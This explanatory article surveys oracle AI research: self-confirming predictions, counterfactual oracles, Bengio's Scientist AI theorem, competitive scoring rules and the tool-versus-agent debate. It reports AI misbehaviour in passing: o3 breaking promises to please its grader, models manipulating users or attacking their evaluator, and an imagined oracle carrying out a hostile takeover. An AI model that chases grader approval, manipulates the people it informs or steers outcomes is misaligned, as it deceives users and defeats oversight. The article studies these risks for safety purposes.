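- A predictor may believe that some forecaster, possibly itself, is always right. If it keeps revising its picture of the future until that forecaster's predictions match what follows, it will end up at a self-confirming prediction.
- A predictor may simulate itself simulating itself until the innermost copy crashes. Each outer copy then predicts how the world would respond to the prediction inside it, which brings the answer one step closer to a self-confirming one.
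- People may ask the same question repeatedly while the predictor takes its previous answers into account, until the answer stops changing.

Maxwell suggested asking the predictor what would happen if people ignored its predictions and those of any other highly accurate forecaster. This extends Armstrong's counterfactual question to other forecasters. In these cases, a self-confirming prediction comes from how the predictor reasons or how people use it, and may appear even if training never rewarded one.

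In a 2024 LessWrong exchange about the same distinction, one participant argued that careful credit assignment (choosing which results count towards training) would solve the problem, and described this as the core of the counterfactual oracle. Another replied that a superintelligent model could deduce from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it had never seen one in training.

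The second participant imagined an oracle that has to complete a piece of text. The oracle considers whether a hostile AI has already taken over and filled the solar system with completions designed to corrupt it. It concludes that one of these is the most likely completion, writes it, becomes corrupted by reading its own output, and carries out the takeover it had predicted. The first participant found this far-fetched and thought that AI agents posed more pressing problems. A model can know that a self-confirming prediction exists without having a reason to make it. The story also works only if the oracle thinks the takeover is likely before it has written anything.

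### Training that ignores consequences

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero, has proposed "Scientist AI", a system built around a predictor that has no preferences about the effects of its predictions. Bengio's 2025 paper takes up Armstrong's counterfactual query by name. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest current argument that training can produce such a predictor. As Heitzig observes, the 2026 design predicts what will happen once somebody has read the answer, so its safety cannot depend on the form of the question.

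The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Most sources enter as records of what somebody said. For example, a newspaper's claim that a bank is sound becomes "the newspaper said that the bank is sound", and the predictor must estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that the predictor will learn to explain what people say instead of imitating their goals. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much.

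The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's released predictions are never used to change or select the model. Engineers therefore cannot choose between saved versions of the model by checking which one's released forecasts turned out better. They can add observed results to a larger dataset, but only for a later training run. A counterfactual oracle avoids learning through the influence of its own answers by learning from a random sample of answers that are kept hidden, and Scientist AI avoids it by learning from data that its answers can no longer affect.

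Bengio and colleagues also define the requirement mathematically. Training must treat two possible futures alike if they are equally likely beforehand and the past does not distinguish them. In their example, a number z moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is self-confirming, so a predictor could push z towards a chosen target without giving a false probability.

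A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down must treat z and −z as mirror images, so if it announces 0.6 at z = 3, it must announce 0.4 at z = −3. It therefore cannot pull z towards 5 from both sides. But it can pull z towards 0, because that pull is its own mirror image, and doing so would also make later values of z easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry requirement does not prevent steering towards targets like this, and that it is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

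Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than the designers allow, compared with giving no answers. Bengio and colleagues consider the models that engineers could get by filling a network with random numbers before training, and group them into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous models in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

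The proof is short, because if the share of dangerous models is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, it can't exceed that overall. Showing that both factors are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all of them would be 10^−20,000. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous models.

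The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and a model with a hidden goal might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that the required pattern of errors is rare whatever causes it. But a pattern can be rare among all possible sets of answers and still be common among the networks that predict well. If Hubinger is right that far-sighted models are simpler, they might make up a large share of the models within some low range of error, or training might favour them. In either case, the bound would offer little protection.

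Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous models in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. They offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor's probabilities approach the ideal ones implied by its data and starting assumptions, and the predictor is then safe if the guardrail would be adequate with those ideal probabilities. This result does not cover what might happen before training gets that far.

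The argument addresses some of Dai's worries better than others. A hostile party that seizes the training signal later cannot alter data that engineers have already fixed, though Bengio and colleagues have to assume that nobody rigged the data beforehand. They count a predictor as mistaken if it gives too much weight to the possibility that a hidden schemer is behind its data. If the ideal probabilities favour such a schemer, the theorem offers no protection. The theorem also leaves out harm from ordinary errors caused by limited data or computing power, so some of Dai's concern about approximation remains unanswered. It does not cover misuse, interactions between several predictors or the safety of agents built on the predictor either.

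### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far models act on what they believe their grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Finally, they gave the copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

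| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on average when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Højmark and colleagues think tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many training tasks.

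This is close to the difference between Dai's two models. A model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the grader's approval behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Here, training moved a real model towards pursuing the grader's approval.

The result is only indirect evidence about supervised predictors. Reinforcement learning rewarded o3 for the results of its outputs, whereas a supervised predictor learns from correct answers that it had no part in producing. The experiment also did not test whether o3 would give up reward in one episode to gain more in another, or try to make the world easier to predict. But developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning after training them to predict text, so an oracle built from a chatbot could inherit the tendency that Højmark and colleagues measured.

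## Whether so restricted an oracle is worth having

A counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which nobody heard its answer, and people can only ask it questions whose answers a machine can later check. In *Contest* (2019), a post that offered money for good questions, Armstrong conceded that this safety has drawbacks. People could not ask whatever they liked or discuss a question with the oracle to clarify its terms, and the answer might describe "another world, that we don't inhabit".

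How much this matters depends on how people will use the answer. An investor wants to know what a company will actually earn, and the 26 imaginary companies each earned 30% more than the forecast people read. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall wants to know what will happen if nobody reacts to a warning, which is close to what a counterfactual oracle predicts.

### The $1,000 contest

Armstrong offered a $350 prize for each type of oracle, counterfactual and low-bandwidth, and set aside $300 to share among interesting entries that did not win. Entries closed at the end of 31 August 2019. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how to work out the oracle's score by the end of it.

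Armstrong's sample question concerned a funder choosing among a million projects on AI safety. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year, and judging which did better. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat a random rival most consistently. This loosens the second restriction, because the program only has to compare a hidden answer with a human verdict and doesn't have to recognise good research itself. But if the program can score an answer only when the random draw includes the team the oracle named, it would almost never score one with a million teams, so the funder would need a shortlist.

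Armstrong announced the results in June 2020 and gave the counterfactual prize to Dai. In Armstrong's view, the best entries asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One of Dai's questions was which posts would be most popular on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period.

Suppose somebody asks on 1 March for the ten posts that readers would rate highest by the end of May. The oracle writes ten posts and stores them. Without an erasure, researchers read them the same day and get three months of the forum's best work at once. If there is an erasure, the posts stay hidden, the researchers carry on as usual, and at the end of May a program measures how closely the posts resemble the ten that readers rated highest. The oracle therefore does best to write what the researchers would have written.

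For this kind of question, the gap between the silent world and the real one does little harm. A proof that researchers would have written in May is just as valid if they read it in March. They could then ask about the following three months, and the next ten posts would build on the first ten. However, a post that reports an experiment would contain the oracle's guess at the results, since nobody has run the experiment. Readers may also give high ratings to posts that are wrong.

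Dai warned that if the program measuring similarity is a machine learning model, the oracle might write posts that attack it, and people might have to fall back on a cruder measure. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the popular posts to manipulate people. The suggested remedy was to predict a private forum inside a safety team. Dai also admitted that the idea was not very new, because it resembled Christiano's counterfactual oversight and the older practice of training machines to imitate people.

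### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer does not hide anybody else's. Suppose two forecasters in the petrol town each run a counterfactual oracle, with separate random devices and an erasure rate of 1 in 100. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the town still hears the second oracle's forecast, p, 99 times out of 100. The first oracle's best answer is then

0.99 × (0.2 + 0.5p) + 0.01 × 0.35.

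If the two oracles are alike, their forecasts settle where this expression equals p, at about 0.399. A single oracle would answer 0.35. Each oracle predicts the world in which its own answer stays hidden, yet together they arrive almost at the self-confirming forecast of 0.4. In the bank example, two such oracles could settle near 0.9 and make a run likely, even though neither gains anything from its own influence.

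Sharing one random device would bring the petrol forecasts back to 0.35. But every forecaster whose answers people act on would have to use it, and rival firms that trade on their forecasts may not want to withhold them at the same time. Armstrong's contest avoided the problem by requiring anyone who used several oracles on one question to explain why this would work.

Hubinger's entry proposed that after an erasure, a person should answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program should compare the person's answer with the oracle's hidden answer. The oracle could then learn to give better answers than an unaided person could. But the person reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions, so those answers still help determine what counts as correct. Another participant worried that the oracle might shape these smaller answers to make the main answer easier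 to predict. The reply was that an oracle whose goal covers only its current question has no reason to do this, and that one with broader goals would be dangerous however people used it. Armstrong later awarded Christiano $50 for a critique of Hubinger's idea.

Oracles can also affect each other across time. One entrant suggested that the user promise to wait a week after an erasure and then write the most useful message they could send to their past self. The oracle's task is to predict that message. But the entrant warned that the user, when writing it, might consult an oracle about the following week and copy its answer into the message. Through a chain of such steps, a text from ten weeks ahead could reach the present, and if a hostile AI had taken over by then, it could have written the text.

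The entrant at first concluded that nobody should use oracles that can give long answers. The discussion led to a fix in which, after an erasure, people stop using oracles for as long as the period the hidden answer covered. This breaks the chain, but only if everyone else stops using theirs too. It also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that takes over within the period a single oracle forecasts.

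### Forecasts for each course of action

Two later proposals try to predict the world in which people do hear the answer. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* starts with the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

As in the Covid-19 example, no single public forecast can be right, because the hospital gives extra care if the forecast is high and withholds it if the forecast is low. Under the squared penalty, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the care. Its expected penalty is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for announcing 90%. A counterfactual oracle would announce 90%, and the hospital would rightly provide the care. But that oracle learns only from patients whose forecasts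 stayed hidden, and those patients would have gone without the extra care.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. Honest forecasts would put the risk of death at 20% with extra care and 90% without. The hospital then provides the care, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely says 95% with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the expected penalty is only 0.09 because a death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient gets the extra care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem arises with a single forecaster under any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast.

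Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. If both tell the same lie, they tie and score zero. If one of them switches to the honest 20%, the hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast and provides the care. The honest predictor's penalty is 0.16 and the liar's is about 0.72, so the honest predictor wins by 0.56. False hope fails too, because the hospital would act on it and the honest rival would win. A predictor gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, since that makes the rival's task easier too.

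Hudson proved that with this kind of scoring, the decision-maker chooses the best action whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts. Only rules that make one predictor's gain another's loss can guarantee this. The method also works for long lists of options, since picking the best of 1,000 actions takes about ten comparisons. However, the actions need precise descriptions. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence which dish the diner orders there.

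Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose actions using a model's forecasts, and training rewarded the model for how its forecasts affected that choice. Under ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving early. Under competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user did better.

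In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

The main proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose one of the hospital's predictors has no information and always predicts 50%. Its squared penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting it from the other predictor's penalty doesn't change that predictor's incentive to mislead. Using two copies of one model avoids this problem, but using models from competing companies might not.

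### A range instead of a number

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question because someone who asks "what would happen if I never learned the answer?" already expects to learn it, so the premise is false. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer. Since several answers to that question might be self-confirming, Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities. A rule fixed in advance determines the set, which leaves the oracle nothing to choose.

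The rule requires the smallest set that stays correct however people read it. If readers settle on one number in the set, or on a narrower part of it, the resulting chance must still lie in the set. The chance must also lie in the set if the oracle gives no answer.

The simplest version allows only unbroken ranges. In the petrol town example, the calculation starts at 0.35, the chance with no forecast, and repeated corrections move it towards 0.4, so the oracle reports "0.35 to 0.4".

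Heitzig proved that the range runs from the silent baseline to a self-confirming answer in this way under two conditions. First, as a single-number forecast rises, the outcome must change without jumps and never fall. Second, the reaction to a range must lie between the weakest and strongest reactions to the numbers inside it. The petrol town meets the first condition, and it meets the second if drivers who hear "0.35 to 0.4" behave as they would on hearing some number in that range.

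In the intensive care unit, the outcome jumps at 70%, and the same procedure gives a range of 20% to 90%. That range is correct but nearly useless to a doctor, who would learn far more from Hudson's pair of forecasts.

The rule can also leave out possibilities that matter. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely a start-up is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be self-confirming, and the chance with no forecast is 0.4. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because repeated forecasting from 0.4 drifts downwards. A variant that must include every self-confirming answer gives 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder very little. Someone other than the oracle still has to choose between the variants.

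The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many reports it will never make. Outcomes can correct only its estimate for the report it does make. Heitzig leaves open how to make the other estimates reliable.

In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, the predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and separate code chooses among the self-confirming answers using written criteria that people can audit. The code can select the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which in the bank example means announcing 0.1 rather than 0.9. If no answer is self-confirming, the code can release the one that comes closest.

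This code does steer the bank's customers, but it follows a written rule that others can inspect. Heitzig suggests that the code could instead use the range. That rule ignores which outcome is better, so it needs no definition of harm, but it cannot favour the outcome in which the bank survives. The audited code can favour that outcome if its designers have defined harm sensibly and the predictor estimates it well.

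### Tools and agents

A wider doubt applies to any AI that only informs people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. A tool AI computes and displays information for a person to act on, without acting itself. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted the argument, gives his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but has no goal to maximise. Karnofsky thought more powerful AI could work the same way.

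Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program. In one of his examples, adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. An AI that chose its answers to make the patient's beliefs turn out accurate could count this as a success.

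Yudkowsky also doubted that human approval would add much safety once plans became too complicated to check. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have to trust the prediction without being able to check it. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky argued that a badly specified tool would fail in much the same way as a badly specified agent, though he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

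Karnofsky expected most software to keep making suggestions to people. Yudkowsky pointed out that much of it already acts without human approval. Computers reassign their own memory, factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could approve them. A system administrator commented under Karnofsky's post that the usual practice is to write a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, let it act on them with as little human input as possible.

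The writer Gwern Branwen developed the economic side of this argument in a 2016 essay. As Steven Byrnes explains in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), the argument is that even if people could build a safe oracle, they would still have an incentive to build agents, because an AI that can act can do more, better and faster. Preventing this would require everyone to agree never to build an agent, and such an agreement would be very hard to keep.

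Byrnes thought the difficulty of agreeing on limits for AI was a reason to favour oracles. People will need to agree on a limit because, however safe a design is, a less restricted one will always be more powerful. A rule that advanced AIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and inspectors might be able to check it, whereas a rule about how much influence an agent may have would be vague from the start. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to delete a few safeguards from an existing agent. If the oracle was not powerful enough, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent.

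All this assumed that somebody had already made the oracle safe. The replies focused on competition, and one commenter expected any company profiting from automation to insist that its next upgrade was still ordinary, narrow software. In 2022, Byrnes noted that the post had some errors and did not reflect Byrnes's current thinking.

The market has so far developed as Branwen predicted, and by December 2026 leading AI companies were selling agents to the public. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and described two uses for a predictor that is not an agent.

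In the nearer term, the predictor can serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of untrusted agents as well as its own answers. This makes it useful to companies that don't intend to give up agents.

The later use is to build an agent out of the predictor. A program would query the predictor for how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and use the answers to choose an action. Dai had similarly proposed, in the 2019 contest, asking a counterfactual oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee could also have the oracle predict the results of several actions before recommending one. In both schemes, the whole system is an agent even though the component that answers questions remains an oracle.

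Bengio told Wiblin that much of the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused for such an agent, though the paper that followed in July does not cover such agents. He also expected Scientist AI to be at least as capable as present systems. Wiblin asked why the leading companies were not investing in it, then, and Bengio answered that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and training a model to match the largest commercial ones would cost billions.
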